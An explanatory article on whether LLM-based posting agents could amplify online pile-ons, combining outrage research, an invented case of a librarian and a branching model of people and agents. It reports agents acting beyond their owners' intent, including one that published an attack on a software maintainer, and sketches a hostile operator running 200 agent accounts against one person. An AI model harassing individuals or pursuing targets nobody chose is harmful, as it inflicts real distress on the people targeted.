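# Could populations of AI agents amplify online outrage and pile-ons against individuals?

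## What an outrage cascade is, and where AI agents enter it

On social media, very large numbers of strangers can see the same remark and answer it within minutes. Most remarks draw little response, but occasionally one draws anger, the anger draws more people, and within hours thousands of accounts are condemning one person who may never have had an audience before. Regulators and researchers call this a pile-on. Until recently, joining in with a fluent, relevant reply almost always took a person. Software built on language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) can now also read a post, write a reply and publish it without anyone approving the wording. Whether such software makes pile-ons larger, more frequent or more sudden, or calms them, depends on how pile-ons work and how the software responds to them.

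Moral outrage is a feeling such as anger, disgust or contempt about a perceived breach of one's own morals, combined with blaming someone, holding them responsible or wanting them punished. This definition follows Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), who used theirs to classify tweets in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Someone who writes that a flood has left them miserable is expressing negative feeling but not outrage, because nobody caused the flood. Brady and colleagues trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets from episodes of public anger and compared its results with those of an ordinary negative-sentiment detector. The two agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.11, so counting negative posts is a poor way to measure how many express outrage.

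Anger tends to lead to confrontation, while disgust tends to lead to gossip and exclusion, which are less risky for the person doing them. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) draws on earlier psychology research which found that people express more anger when a wrong affects them and more disgust when it affects others. Most people who join a pile-on are reacting to a wrong that affected someone else.

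An outrage cascade is a series of outraged posts in which earlier posts cause later ones. Ten thousand viewers who separately get angry at a televised speech are not a cascade. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (2017) hypothesizes that a cascade grows when a few people condemn someone, others who happen to see the condemnation join them, and the larger group becomes visible to even more people. Research has also found that people share posts more often when the posts contain more moral-emotional words. This tendency, called moral contagion, would speed up the cascade.

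A pile-on happens when many accounts condemn or abuse one person within a short time, whether or not anyone organised it. Cascades often produce pile-ons, but a cascade can target a company or a law instead of a person, and an organiser with five hundred accounts can produce a pile-on without a cascade.

### One day, hour by hour

In an invented example, at eight in the morning, a school librarian named Ruth Calder posts a photograph of a skip full of books to her 340 followers, with the caption "Finally, some room on the shelves!" By nine she has three replies, including one from a former pupil asking whether a charity could have used the books.

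At ten an account with 60,000 followers reposts the picture and adds "A school librarian, everybody." By eleven there are 150 replies, mostly along the lines of "sad to see" and "did nobody think to ask the parents?" At noon, when there are 900, Ruth explains that a pipe had burst and the books were black with mould. Hardly anyone reads this, because people are sharing a screenshot of her first post, which doesn't include the explanation. At one o'clock somebody recognises the gate behind the skip and names the school, and sixty people write politely to the head teacher to ask about the school's policy on disposing of books. The peak comes between three and four, when 3,000 messages arrive, or fifty a minute. By midnight the total is 11,000 and new messages have almost stopped. The school has asked Ruth to stay at home the next day while it looks into the matter.

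At ten seconds each, the messages would take her thirty hours to read. Nobody threatened her, few of the messages would break any platform's rules, and most of the writers would have been willing to say the same thing to her face.

*Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) reports from earlier research that as a crowd of possible punishers grows, each member punishes only slightly less, so the total punishment rises steeply. If a crowd doubled and each member punished 10% less, the target would still receive 80% more punishment. The paper also says that punishing someone in a small community used to have consequences for the punisher, who had to go on living beside them. A stranger can reproach Ruth in a few seconds and doesn't have to live beside her afterwards.

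The size of the crowd also affects how observers judge each commenter. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*, Sawaoka and Monin (2018) showed 3,377 participants racist, sexist or unpatriotic posts with outraged comments beneath them and asked what they thought of one commenter. Participants thought worse of that commenter when many others had commented too, because the larger response made them feel sorry for the offender.

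### Neighbouring things

The three replies Ruth had by nine o'clock were ordinary criticism, and so were most of the 11,000 when read individually. The two situations differ in the number and speed of replies, but nobody has set a threshold for either. Delia Rickard's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025), an independent review of Australian law, recommended a statutory definition of a "volumetric attack", its term for a pile-on. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (April 2026) left the recommendation open, on the grounds that a lasting definition would need careful testing.

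The usual remedies for bullying (blocking the account, reporting it, prosecuting its owner) assume that it comes from one person. *Adolescents' Long‐Term Identity Tension After Politicized Cyber Shaming* (2026), drawing on research on shaming, distinguishes such bullying, which tends to grow out of a conflict between two people, from public shaming, which marks someone as a breaker of norms in front of an audience and warns the bystanders. The difference may be slight for the target. Valenzuela-García, Maldonado-Guzmán and colleagues (2023) argue in *Too Lucky to Be a Victim?* that similar hateful messages from many people can have the same effect as repeated contact by a single harasser, even where the law would punish none of the senders.

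Official sources differ on whether they treat pile-ons as organised campaigns. *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, defines pile-on harassment as several people sending harassing messages to a victim, and expressly includes someone who notices a pile-on under way and decides to join. *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, refers to "coordinated pile-ons". *What does Ofcom's VAWG guidance mean for women and girls?*, by the charity Refuge, describes Ofcom's category as groups of perpetrators coordinating to abuse women. Ruth's day falls outside Ofcom's category, and would fit the Law Commission's only if the messages amounted to harassment.

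Many real cases fall somewhere between spontaneous and organised. New America's *Indirect Swarming and Its Threat to Democracies* (2024), a brief from an American think tank, describes "amplifiers", accounts with many followers that point to a target in coded language ("You know what to do!") and can later deny having meant anything by it. The account that mocked Ruth might have been doing this or might just have been annoyed, and the replies would look the same either way. The number of hostile messages also doesn't show how many people are angry because, as Rickard notes, even a few trolls or a single automated source can flood a target with messages.

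### What it does to the target

There is plenty of evidence that online abuse harms people, though little of it is about pile-ons alone. *Networks of Negativity* cites a systematic review in which 42 of 43 studies found that online harassment or stalking harmed adult victims, with effects including depression, anxiety, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. In *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence Against Politically Active Women*, a review of research, 35% of the studies reported that women felt isolated and 16% reported shame or lost confidence. These are percentages of studies, so they don't directly measure how many women felt this way. One journalist came to believe the comments, saying "maybe I am a bad journalist."

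Besides affecting mood, public shaming has cost people their jobs and has preceded suicides, as Chen, Dunn and colleagues (2025) recount in *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*. Rickard quotes a woman who said racist abusers followed her onto every platform she used. She took three months off work, partly because of the abuse, and stopped posting pictures of her children. In the three cases that *From victimhood to agency* (2026) examines, individual comments built up into a lasting sense of being watched and judged.

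The speed of a pile-on probably matters as well as its size. The Spanish influencer Alexandra Pereira, whose case Valenzuela-García and colleagues describe, counted more than 70,000 hate messages on one magazine's forums over eight years, about 24 a day. At the peak of the episode that New America analysed, women who had resigned from Twitter's safety council were receiving 4,000 notifications every twenty minutes. At that rate, 70,000 notifications would arrive in under six hours. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a notification may be only a repost, but they give an idea of the difference in speed.

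Most of this abuse was threatening, racist or sexual, so we cannot tell from these studies how much of the harm came from the content and how much from the quantity. The effect of several thousand mild reproaches is still largely inferred. Quantity is also hard to address in law. Rickard found that Australian investigators weigh each post separately against a threshold, so an attack can be overwhelming even if no single post qualifies for removal. The Law Commission acknowledged the harm but advised against a specific offence, partly because a pile-on can involve thousands of messages a minute.

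### What a posting agent consists of

An AI agent here means a program that uses a language model to read content and act on it, for example by posting, without a person approving each step. It has four parts. The model turns text into further text. The standing instructions are written once by the operator and given to the model with every call, such as "You run a friendly account about schools. Join discussions that parents would care about." The memory stores notes, such as whom the account has argued with and what it has said before, because a model ordinarily carries nothing over from one call to the next. The loop runs every few minutes, or whenever a notification arrives. Each time, the program fetches new posts, sends them to the model with the instructions and relevant notes, carries out the model's decision (reply, like, repost or ignore), and updates the notes.

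Suppose such a program fetches Ruth's photograph at 11.20, with 200 reproachful replies attached. The model receives these along with an instruction to join discussions that parents would care about, and it generates a reply. The operator wrote that instruction weeks earlier, has never heard of Ruth, and may be asleep.

Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes a real example of the same pattern. The news site 404 Media received an email objecting to one of its articles, signed by an agent called "Kudzu" running on somebody's laptop. According to the email, the owner had told the agent to earn money and it had failed. A linked blog post by the agent listed $147.17 in computing costs for the owner and no earnings. Koebler traces the recent wave to the popularity, earlier in 2026, of tools such as Moltbot, which let people give a model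 access to their email, accounts and even bank.

The scripted bots of the 2010s were simpler. A typical one reposted anything with a given hashtag, or published sentences from a prepared list at set times. These bots could inflate a count and push a topic up a trending list, but their repeated wording made them recognizable as bots, and none could have answered Ruth's point about the mould. A person also chose their targets, whereas an AI agent with a loose instruction can end up pursuing a target its operator never chose.

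### How many there are

Nobody knows what share of social media accounts are automated, and the estimates measure different things. In the best-known academic estimate, published in 2017, Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active English-language Twitter accounts were bots. Twitter for years told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it counted. Both figures could be right, because an automated account isn't necessarily spam and the figures are percentages of different groups of accounts. Both also predate agents built on language models.

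Counts of AI agents are even less reliable. Moltbook, a network meant only for AI agents, advertised about 1.5 million registered agents within days of its launch in January 2026. The security firm Wiz, which got into its database, found some 17,000 human owners behind them, or one for every 88 agents. A registered account may also never post, or may not be run by a program. Counts on ordinary platforms miss agents instead, because an agent posting through its owner's account looks like its owner. Koebler's evidence comes from one newsroom's inbox, and newsrooms attract agents whose owners want publicity. It shows that agents are contacting strangers, but not what share of accounts are agents. Any percentage given for the agents in a particular pile-on is a guess.

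### Where agents could make a difference

One way AI agents can enter a cascade is through a hostile operator, who uses them to send many messages with little effort. Somebody with a grudge against Ruth could give 200 agent-run accounts a personality each and instruct them all to express disappointment in her. If each account sent 15 messages, she would receive 3,000 differently worded messages, as many as in the worst hour of her day. New America warned in 2024 that the followers of an amplifier might use generative AI in this way, and researchers have since written of "malicious swarms" of agents.

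Agents could also react in parallel with nobody directing them, so a platform looking for an organiser would find none. A thousand owners who don't know one another might have agents that all follow news about schools and all fetch the same screenshot between three and four o'clock. If many of the agents run on the same model, they may react to the post in the same way, a tendency called correlated response. This could equally help Ruth, if a thousand agents all passed over her post. A single agent can also start an episode. In February 2026, one published an attack on the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh.

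Other agents write nothing hostile but still spread hostile material when they rank, summarise or search. The head teacher asks an assistant what the sixty emails are about and reads that a librarian faces widespread criticism for throwing books away. A program that watches for trending stories alerts a local reporter. A year later, an employer's search agent reports the affair without mentioning the mould. These agents add no replies, but they bring the accusation to people who would not otherwise have seen it, including some with power over the librarian.

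The same abilities could calm a thread. An agent could post Ruth's explanation under every copy of the screenshot within a minute of it appearing, which none of her friends could do. It could ask a question instead of judging, or interrupt a run of angry replies with a dull one. A summary could start with the burst pipe. An assistant could tell its owner, before he posts, that 900 people have already made his point.

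A neutral reply meant to calm a thread still adds to Ruth's notifications, so the thread can grow milder on average while the number of replies she receives goes up. Corrections can also provoke outrage. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* reports that when Twitter's fact-checking notes appeared on misleading posts, moral outrage in the replies rose by 16%. Measured separately, anger rose by 13.2% and disgust by 4.7%. A note on the post that mocked Ruth might draw the crowd away from her but send part of it after the person who wrote that post.

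## How outrage spreads among people

The response to Ruth Calder's photograph grew from three replies at nine in the morning to 3,000 messages an hour by mid-afternoon. Several human reactions may have contributed. People share posts that combine moral judgement with emotion. They learn which remarks earn likes and which the people around them consider normal. They overestimate how angry the writers of other posts were, and they treat a large number of shares as a sign that something serious has happened. Psychologists have studied these reactions separately, mostly on Twitter and with American political topics, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

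### Moral words and sharing

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted a word as "moral-emotional" if it appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, as "kill", "protest" and "compassion" did. Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. The increase was larger within liberal and conservative networks than between them, so the words helped tweets spread mainly among people who already agreed.

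The finding concerns moral feeling in general, not just outrage, since the listed words include "compassion". A post can also express contempt without using any of these words, as the one that exposed Ruth to 60,000 followers did ("A school librarian, everybody.").

Researchers express such an effect as an incidence rate ratio (IRR), the factor that multiplies an expected count when a predictor rises by one. They estimate it with a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary enormously, as retweets do: most posts get none and a few get thousands. The model adds up contributions on a logarithmic scale:

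log(expected shares) = a + b × (number of moral-emotional words) + other terms

The IRR is e raised to the power b. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers, so each additional word multiplies the expected shares by the IRR, and four words multiply them by the IRR to the fourth power. An IRR of 1.20 gives 1.20⁴ ≈ 2.07, and an IRR of 1.13 gives 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63. If a similar post without such words would get 100 shares on average, a post with four would get 207 at the higher IRR and 163 at the lower. This assumes that the fourth word adds as much as the first, which may not be true in a short post. The averages also don't describe a typical post, because a few very widely shared posts pull them up and most posts get few shares whatever their wording.

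### The X, Y and Z objection

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that such a correlation reveals why people share. They reproduced the original result on the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two, the collections about COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation. When Burton and colleagues added the controls from the 2017 study, such as the writer's number of followers, the COVID-19 effect disappeared (IRR 1.01). In tweets about #MeToo, moral-emotional words predicted less sharing (IRR 0.91).

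They then reran the regression with a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, with IRRs from 1.01 to 1.13. In five of the six, the letter count fitted the data better than the count of moral-emotional words alone. The full model, which also counts purely moral and purely emotional words, did better, but it still fitted worse than the letter count in two collections.

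In a very large collection of posts, almost any feature can correlate with something that affects retweeting. The number of Zs in a tweet, for instance, could correlate with retweets without causing them, because longer tweets tend to contain more of every letter. People also follow others who resemble them, so an angry post can spread through a group because its members already shared the anger, even if its wording has no effect.

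Researchers have no agreed rule for which controls to include or whether to leave out the handful of most-shared tweets, so Burton and colleagues also ran dozens of defensible versions of the analysis on each of their three largest collections. Depending on the collection and the version, moral-emotional words increased sharing, reduced it or made no detectable difference. The typical effect was positive for COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation and slightly negative for #MeToo.

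In response, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the 2017 study on 849,266 messages. They registered their analysis plan in advance and got an IRR of 1.15. They also pooled all the available evidence, 27 studies from five independent labs with 4.8 million messages. FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry on *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, gives the pooled IRR from the published abstract as 1.13 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.20). The original estimate is at the top of that range, so it was probably too high. For a post with four moral-emotional words, the interval corresponds to between 26% and 107% more shares.

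The pooled figure shows that the effect does carry over to new data on average, contrary to one of the complaints. The effect also appeared when the researchers measured moral-emotional content with the language model GPT-3.5, which partly answers the complaint about word lists. Registering a plan is a weaker answer to the complaint about researchers' choices. It stops them from picking the analysis that gives the most favorable result, but as Burton and colleagues had already pointed out, the plan is still only one of many defensible ones. The pooled figure doesn't address their main objection, because averaging 27 correlations only gives a more precise correlation. Something else about heated topics could make people both use moral language and share more, and this could affect all 27.

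Evidence about causes has to come from experiments. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which moral-emotional language affected people's intentions to share, although their behaviour on a platform may differ. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020), an earlier theoretical paper, proposes an explanation in which people share moralised posts to reinforce their group identity, such posts attract attention, and platform design, including likes and ranking algorithms, strengthens both tendencies. So it is reasonable to believe that moral wording causes some extra sharing, but the figure of 13% per word is a correlation and may overstate or understate the causal effect.

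The size of the effect depends heavily on how moral content is measured. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a note on work in progress, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model to detect moral content in the three original collections and Burton's six. They found a significant increase in sharing in seven of the nine, often about three times as large as the increase found with word lists, and the figure for #MeToo rose from 0.91 to 1.92. These larger figures call for caution, because greater accuracy hardly explains them. The model matched human coders' judgement of whether a tweet was moral in 72% of cases, against 68% to 70% for the word lists. A change in the model's classification of a whole post may also be a much bigger step than one extra moral word.

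### From shares to hostility

Wide sharing exposes a post to more people, but they won't necessarily be hostile. For *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) used a classifier to identify hateful replies among about 35.5 million replies to 691,234 tweets that American politicians, television journalists and activists posted in 2021. Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet raised the odds that a reply would be hateful by 9% for politicians, 14% for journalists and 21% for activists.

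These changes are modest in absolute terms. On average, 3.26% of the replies to a politician's tweet were hateful, and one more moral-emotional word would raise that to about 3.55%, or three more hateful replies in every thousand. Solovev and Pröllochs also ran the X, Y and Z test, and the letters fitted the data worse than moral language in all three groups, with effects close to zero. The result is still a correlation, and it concerns people with large audiences, but it is harder to dismiss as an accident of big data. The hateful replies appeared beneath the moralised post itself, so someone who condemns a stranger in strong moral terms may attract abuse as well as agreement.

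### Where moral wording fails or backfires

The effect varies with who or what people blame, so an average across topics is of limited use for predicting what will happen to one person. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (Li, Wang and Cao, 2025) examined 189,872 posts about 105 events on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The events covered three subjects. In events about the conduct of front-line officials, such as a police officer who kicked a student, people tend to blame an individual. In those about education policy, they tend to blame rules and institutions, and in those about gender-based violence, they tend to blame both.

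In posts about the conduct of officials, each extra moral-emotional word per 100 characters was associated with about 34% more reposts (IRR 1.337). The increase was only about 4% for education policy (IRR 1.037). For gender-based violence, each extra word was associated with about 16% fewer reposts (IRR 0.844), although moral-emotional words expressing fear were associated with more (IRR 1.314). These ratios are not directly comparable with the Twitter figures because they are based on words per 100 characters.

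Li and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, in which people respond with anger when they hold an individual responsible and more often with sympathy when they see a structural cause. If that is right, moral contagion is strongest when people blame an individual, as they do in pile-ons. For example, "A librarian threw away our children's books" should spread further than "the county has no budget for storing books". The study can't confirm this, because the two kinds of blame appeared in posts about different subjects and the researchers did not measure whom each reader blamed. Weibo's moderators may also restrict posts about systemic failures more than posts about one badly behaved official, which would produce a similar pattern.

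Sharing is also a weak sign of commitment. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of more than a million posts that linked to Change.org petitions, in which outrage helped the posts spread but did not reliably bring signatures. A pile-on doesn't need commitment, though, because a reply takes only a few seconds.

### Likes and local habits

Sharing also affects the person who wrote the post. According to reinforcement learning theory, people repeat actions that are rewarded, especially when the reward is larger than they expected. The 2021 study by Brady and colleagues tested whether likes and shares reinforce outrage in this way, using 12.7 million tweets from the histories of 7,331 users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about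 the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines flight.

Brady and colleagues compared the likes and shares that each user's outraged tweets earned on one day with the number of outraged tweets the user posted the next. They adjusted for the user's followers, general level of activity and feedback on other tweets. When feedback on outrage doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the following day. For somebody who writes ten outraged tweets a day, that is about a quarter of a tweet more. The researchers argue that small effects can add up over time and across a network. This is plausible, but they did not measure the accumulated effect.

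The details fit the theory fairly well. The researchers assumed that users expected the average feedback their outrage had received over the previous seven days. When feedback exceeded that average, users in both groups went on to express more outrage. When it fell short, the politically engaged users expressed less, but the others did not reliably do so, perhaps because people notice receiving likes more than they notice a lack of them. Users with a long history on the platform responded less to the latest feedback, as one would expect if they had already learned what works. Feedback on tweets that were negative but did not express outrage had a smaller effect among the politically engaged and no detectable effect among the rest.

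People also copy what those around them do. Users whose networks contained more ideologically extreme people expressed more outrage, whatever their own ideology, and likes influenced them less. Someone who can see from their feed that outrage is normal has less to learn from likes. The tweet histories can't show whether these networks make people angrier or attract people who are already angry, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 participants each.

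In two experiments, participants scrolled through twelve tweets from a supposed new network. Half the participants saw a feed in which nine of the twelve tweets were outraged, and the rest saw only neutral tweets. They then made 30 choices between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect as many likes as possible. On the first choice, before receiving any likes, those who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one in both experiments. Those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet, by odds of 1.7 to one in one experiment and 1.5 to one in the other.

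In one experiment, outraged tweets then earned more likes regardless of which feed people had seen. The odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% per trial among people who had seen the neutral feed and by 4% among those who had seen the outraged one. In the other experiment, tweets in the style the feed had shown earned more likes, and people again learned to choose that style, though more slowly.

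Twelve tweets therefore had a large immediate effect, while likes worked gradually. Since a pile-on may be over in a day, rewards probably have most of their effect beforehand, by teaching thousands of users over months that cutting remarks earn likes. During the day itself, the example set by earlier replies probably matters more. Someone who comes to Ruth's post at eleven o'clock finds 150 reproachful replies and can see at once what sort of reply people are writing. The experiments probably exaggerate the influence of earlier replies a little, because participants had nothing at stake except likes, chose between ready-made tweets and knew that their task was to please the network.

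Besides seeking approval, people may express outrage to turn others against someone. In one study from the dissertation *The Threat of Virality*, Puryear asked 150 people to write replies to a commenter, either to turn the audience against the commenter or to win approval for themselves. The first group expressed substantially more outrage but didn't feel any more outraged.

### Reading more anger than people feel

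If people express more outrage than they feel, readers may overestimate how angry everyone is. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*. They monitored Twitter for posts about contentious American politics, messaged the writers within fifteen minutes and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the posts and estimated the writers' feelings on the same seven-point scale. In three studies, readers rated the writers' outrage about 0.6 points higher than the writers did, but they did not overestimate the writers' happiness.

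Readers who spent more time on social media learning about politics overestimated outrage more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The gap between the outrage readers perceived and the outrage authors reported may exist because readers expect anger and so find it, because authors exaggerate in public, or because authors played down their anger when a university asked about it. The researchers think readers' expectations are probably an important part of the explanation, because readers' habits predicted the gap and the author characteristics they checked did not.

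A gap of 0.6 points is modest for a single post, but it can grow when people judge a crowd. The researchers assembled two artificial feeds from their collection. The people who wrote the posts had reported the same average outrage in both feeds, but one feed consisted of posts whose outrage readers tended to overestimate. People who saw that feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for the other feed. Their rating was also higher than the 5.30 average that readers had given the same posts one at a time, which suggests that the angriest posts influenced their impression most.

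In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the feed of posts whose outrage readers had overestimated also considered new outraged posts more appropriate for that network. A few heated replies can make a crowd look angrier than it is, which then makes the next heated reply seem normal. But the researchers chose the posts because readers had misjudged them, so we can't infer from the size of the difference how distorted an ordinary feed is.

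The results look reliable. In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, Carriere (2026) found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the original paper's first three studies, but reproduced all the reported effects after correcting it.

### Large numbers as a warning

Readers can also react to a post's popularity without reading any replies. Puryear, Vandello and Gray (2024) propose in *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Fueled by Signals of Virality* that people treat high numbers of likes and shares as evidence of a threat. If thousands of strangers have shared a report of bad behaviour, the behaviour may seem more dangerous or more widespread.

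The researchers first examined 237,230 tweets and found that viral posts drew more outrage, even after accounting for each tweet's content. According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, the topics included climate change, immigration and COVID-19, and the pattern was stronger when a threat matched users' ideological concerns or involved their political opponents. But a post may go viral because it is outrageous, a weakness in such data that Burton and colleagues described. The researchers addressed this in five experiments with 1,499 participants, who expressed more outrage about a post when it was made to look more viral.

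Participants' feelings of danger appeared to explain part of this effect. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers controlled how viral the post looked but only measured how much danger people felt. Danger would also explain some pile-ons better than others. A skip full of books isn't threatening in itself, but a reader who takes it as a sign that schools are purging their libraries might well find 20,000 shares alarming. Outrage leads people to share a post, which raises the visible share count, and the higher count can provoke more outrage.

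### When the crowd makes people sympathise

Large numbers can also have the opposite effect and increase sympathy for the offender, as in Sawaoka and Monin's 2018 experiments. One of the posts in the experiments came from a real case, in which a charity worker had photographed herself making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for silence and respect at Arlington National Cemetery. Stanford News' *When moral outrage goes viral, it can come across as bullying* reports that participants admired a reply condemning her when it stood alone, but thought less of the commenter once many others had echoed it.

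The effect was fairly general. Describing an offender as an up-and-coming comedy actor instead of an ordinary user did not reduce the sympathy. People felt less sympathy for a white supremacist, but they still thought worse of the individuals who had joined in condemning him. The effect was also fairly small, at 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, according to Discover Magazine. The Association for Psychological Science's *How viral outrage can backfire* describes a typical comparison in which participants saw either ten outraged replies or two, so the effect of ten thousand replies is unknown.

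Sympathy and outrage can grow together. In SPSP's *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds*, Sawaoka describes follow-up studies in which people who read many angry replies felt both more outraged and more sympathetic than people who read only a couple. The two feelings roughly cancelled out, so people who read more replies were no more inclined to condemn or punish the offender. This limits the idea that outrage breeds outrage. It also seems to conflict with the experiments on virality, but the studies measured different things. Puryear and colleagues varied how popular a post looked and measured the outrage people expressed, while Sawaoka and Monin varied how many people were attacking someone and measured whether observers wanted that person punished. A high share count may alarm people in a way that many angry replies do not.

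Sympathy for the target can slow a pile-on, but it has two limits. First, it seems not to restrain people who take part. The extra sympathy that observers felt disappeared when Sawaoka and Monin asked participants to write an outraged reply of their own. Second, the audience keeps growing, so the total number of people who join in can rise even if each viewer becomes less likely to do so.

Effron and Brady, whose research Lewis (2025) summarises in *Normalizing*, propose that hearing about the same wrong repeatedly can also soften people's condemnation by dulling their emotional response. They propose a competing process too, in which people who hear the news from many sources draw conclusions about the act from the attention it gets, such as how infamous it must be. Repetition could therefore calm someone who keeps seeing the same screenshot, or persuade them that the affair is a scandal.

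### Which steps need a human reader

Of all these reactions, only sharing can happen without a person. An agent can repost the photograph, and another agent can repost that. The rest take place in somebody's mind: enjoying the likes, judging how angry a crowd is, feeling threatened by a number or feeling sorry for the target. (Agents may also adjust their output to likes, but that is a different process from a person's learning.)

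People react to words, likes, replies and counts on a screen, and an agent can produce all of these. The experiments are good evidence that artificial signals are enough, because participants responded to what they believed other people had done. In the 2021 study by Brady and colleagues, the likes supposedly came from earlier participants, and they still changed what people chose to post. Sawaoka and Monin used angry replies modelled on real ones. Puryear and colleagues changed how viral a post appeared, and people's outrage changed with it.

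An agent could therefore influence a cascade at several points. It could reply to Ruth using moral-emotional words that help the reply spread. By liking someone else's rude reply to her, it could encourage the person who wrote it. If it was among the first dozen to reply, it could help set the tone for people arriving later. Many agents together could make a small minority look like a consensus. Raising the share count would be simplest, because it takes no writing and the total doesn't show readers who shared the post.

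Calmer posts could influence people in the same ways. In the experiments, people who had seen a neutral feed mostly began with a neutral tweet, so early replies that asked Ruth what had happened could set a different example. A flood of hostile agents might also make observers sympathise with her sooner. All of this assumes that readers take the agents for people. None of these experiments tested how readers react when they know that a reply, or half of its likes, came from machines.

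## How adding agents changes the size of a cascade

An agent that posts a hostile reply to Ruth Calder adds one message, but the reply may prompt other people and agents to post, and their messages may prompt more. A simple model borrowed from the study of epidemics gives the total number of messages added. The values in the worked examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real pile-on that included agents.

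### People only

Suppose each hostile post causes k further hostile posts on average. If k is 0.8, a hundred hostile posts lead to 80 more, those 80 lead to 64, and so on. Starting from a single post, the expected total S is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiplying every term by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − k)

This holds as long as k is below 1. The total is 5 when k is 0.8, 10 when k is 0.9 and 20 when k is 0.95, so a small increase in k adds much more to the total when k is already close to 1. If k is 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of people.

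The total of 5 is an average over very different outcomes. If k is 0.8 and hostile replies arrive independently of one another, about 45% of hostile posts will draw no hostile replies, while a few will start long chains.

A pile-on can have many starting points, so chains averaging five posts could add up to the 11,000 messages that Ruth received. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) distinguishes "immigrants", which no earlier event caused, from their "offspring". If the account with 60,000 followers drew 2,200 hostile replies directly, and each of those began a chain averaging five posts, the total would be 11,000. An organiser can supply more starting posts to enlarge a pile-on without changing k. Doubling the number of starting posts doubles the total, as does raising k from 0.8 to 0.9.

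### People and agents together

With agents in the thread, one value of k is no longer enough, because people and agents may respond differently and may provoke different responses. Epidemiologists have the same problem when some groups catch a disease more easily than others. As *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of disease models, explains, they have to count the new cases in each group separately. For people (H) and agents (A) this takes four numbers:

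- k_HH is the number of hostile human posts caused by one hostile human post.
- k_AH is the number of hostile agent posts caused by one hostile human post.
- k_HA is the number of hostile human posts caused by one hostile agent post.
- k_AA is the number of hostile agent posts caused by one hostile agent post.

If one generation contains h hostile posts by people and a by agents, the next will contain on average

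h′ = k_HH × h + k_HA × a

a′ = k_AH × h + k_AA × a

The four numbers form a 2-by-2 matrix, with k_HH and k_HA in the top row and k_AH and k_AA in the bottom row. After a few generations the proportion of agent posts settles down, and from then on both kinds multiply by the same factor, R, in each generation. Replacing h′ with R × h and a′ with R × a, and then eliminating h and a, gives

(R − k_HH)(R − k_AA) = k_HA × k_AH

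This quadratic equation has two solutions, which are the eigenvalues of the matrix. The larger one is the reproduction number:

R = ½ [k_HH + k_AA + √((k_HH − k_AA)² + 4 × k_HA × k_AH)]

If R is below 1 the cascade dies out, and if it is above 1 the cascade can keep growing. *Spreading of Memes on Multiplex Networks* (2018) applies the same rule to memes. Setting R to 1 gives the tipping condition:

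(1 − k_HH)(1 − k_AA) = k_HA × k_AH

The left side measures how far people and agents each are from sustaining a cascade on their own. The right side measures how strongly the two groups provoke each other. If k_HH and k_AA are both below 1, neither group can sustain a cascade alone, but the two together can if the right side is larger than the left.

### Agents that inflame and agents that calm

In a thread where k_HH is 0.8, people alone would produce five hostile posts for each starting post. Adding agents with k_AH = 0.3, k_HA = 0.2 and k_AA = 0.3 raises the reproduction number to 0.9 and the expected total from 5 to 12.5. This happens even though these agents are less easily provoked than people, and people respond to them much less than to one another.

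This total comes from tracing the effects of one human post. It causes 0.3 agent posts, each of which starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, agent posts. The resulting 0.43 or so agent posts cause 0.2 × 0.43, or about 0.086, further human posts. With the agents present, each human post leads to about 0.886 more human posts instead of 0.8. The expected number of human posts is 1/(1 − 0.886), or about 8.75, and the agents add another 3.75.

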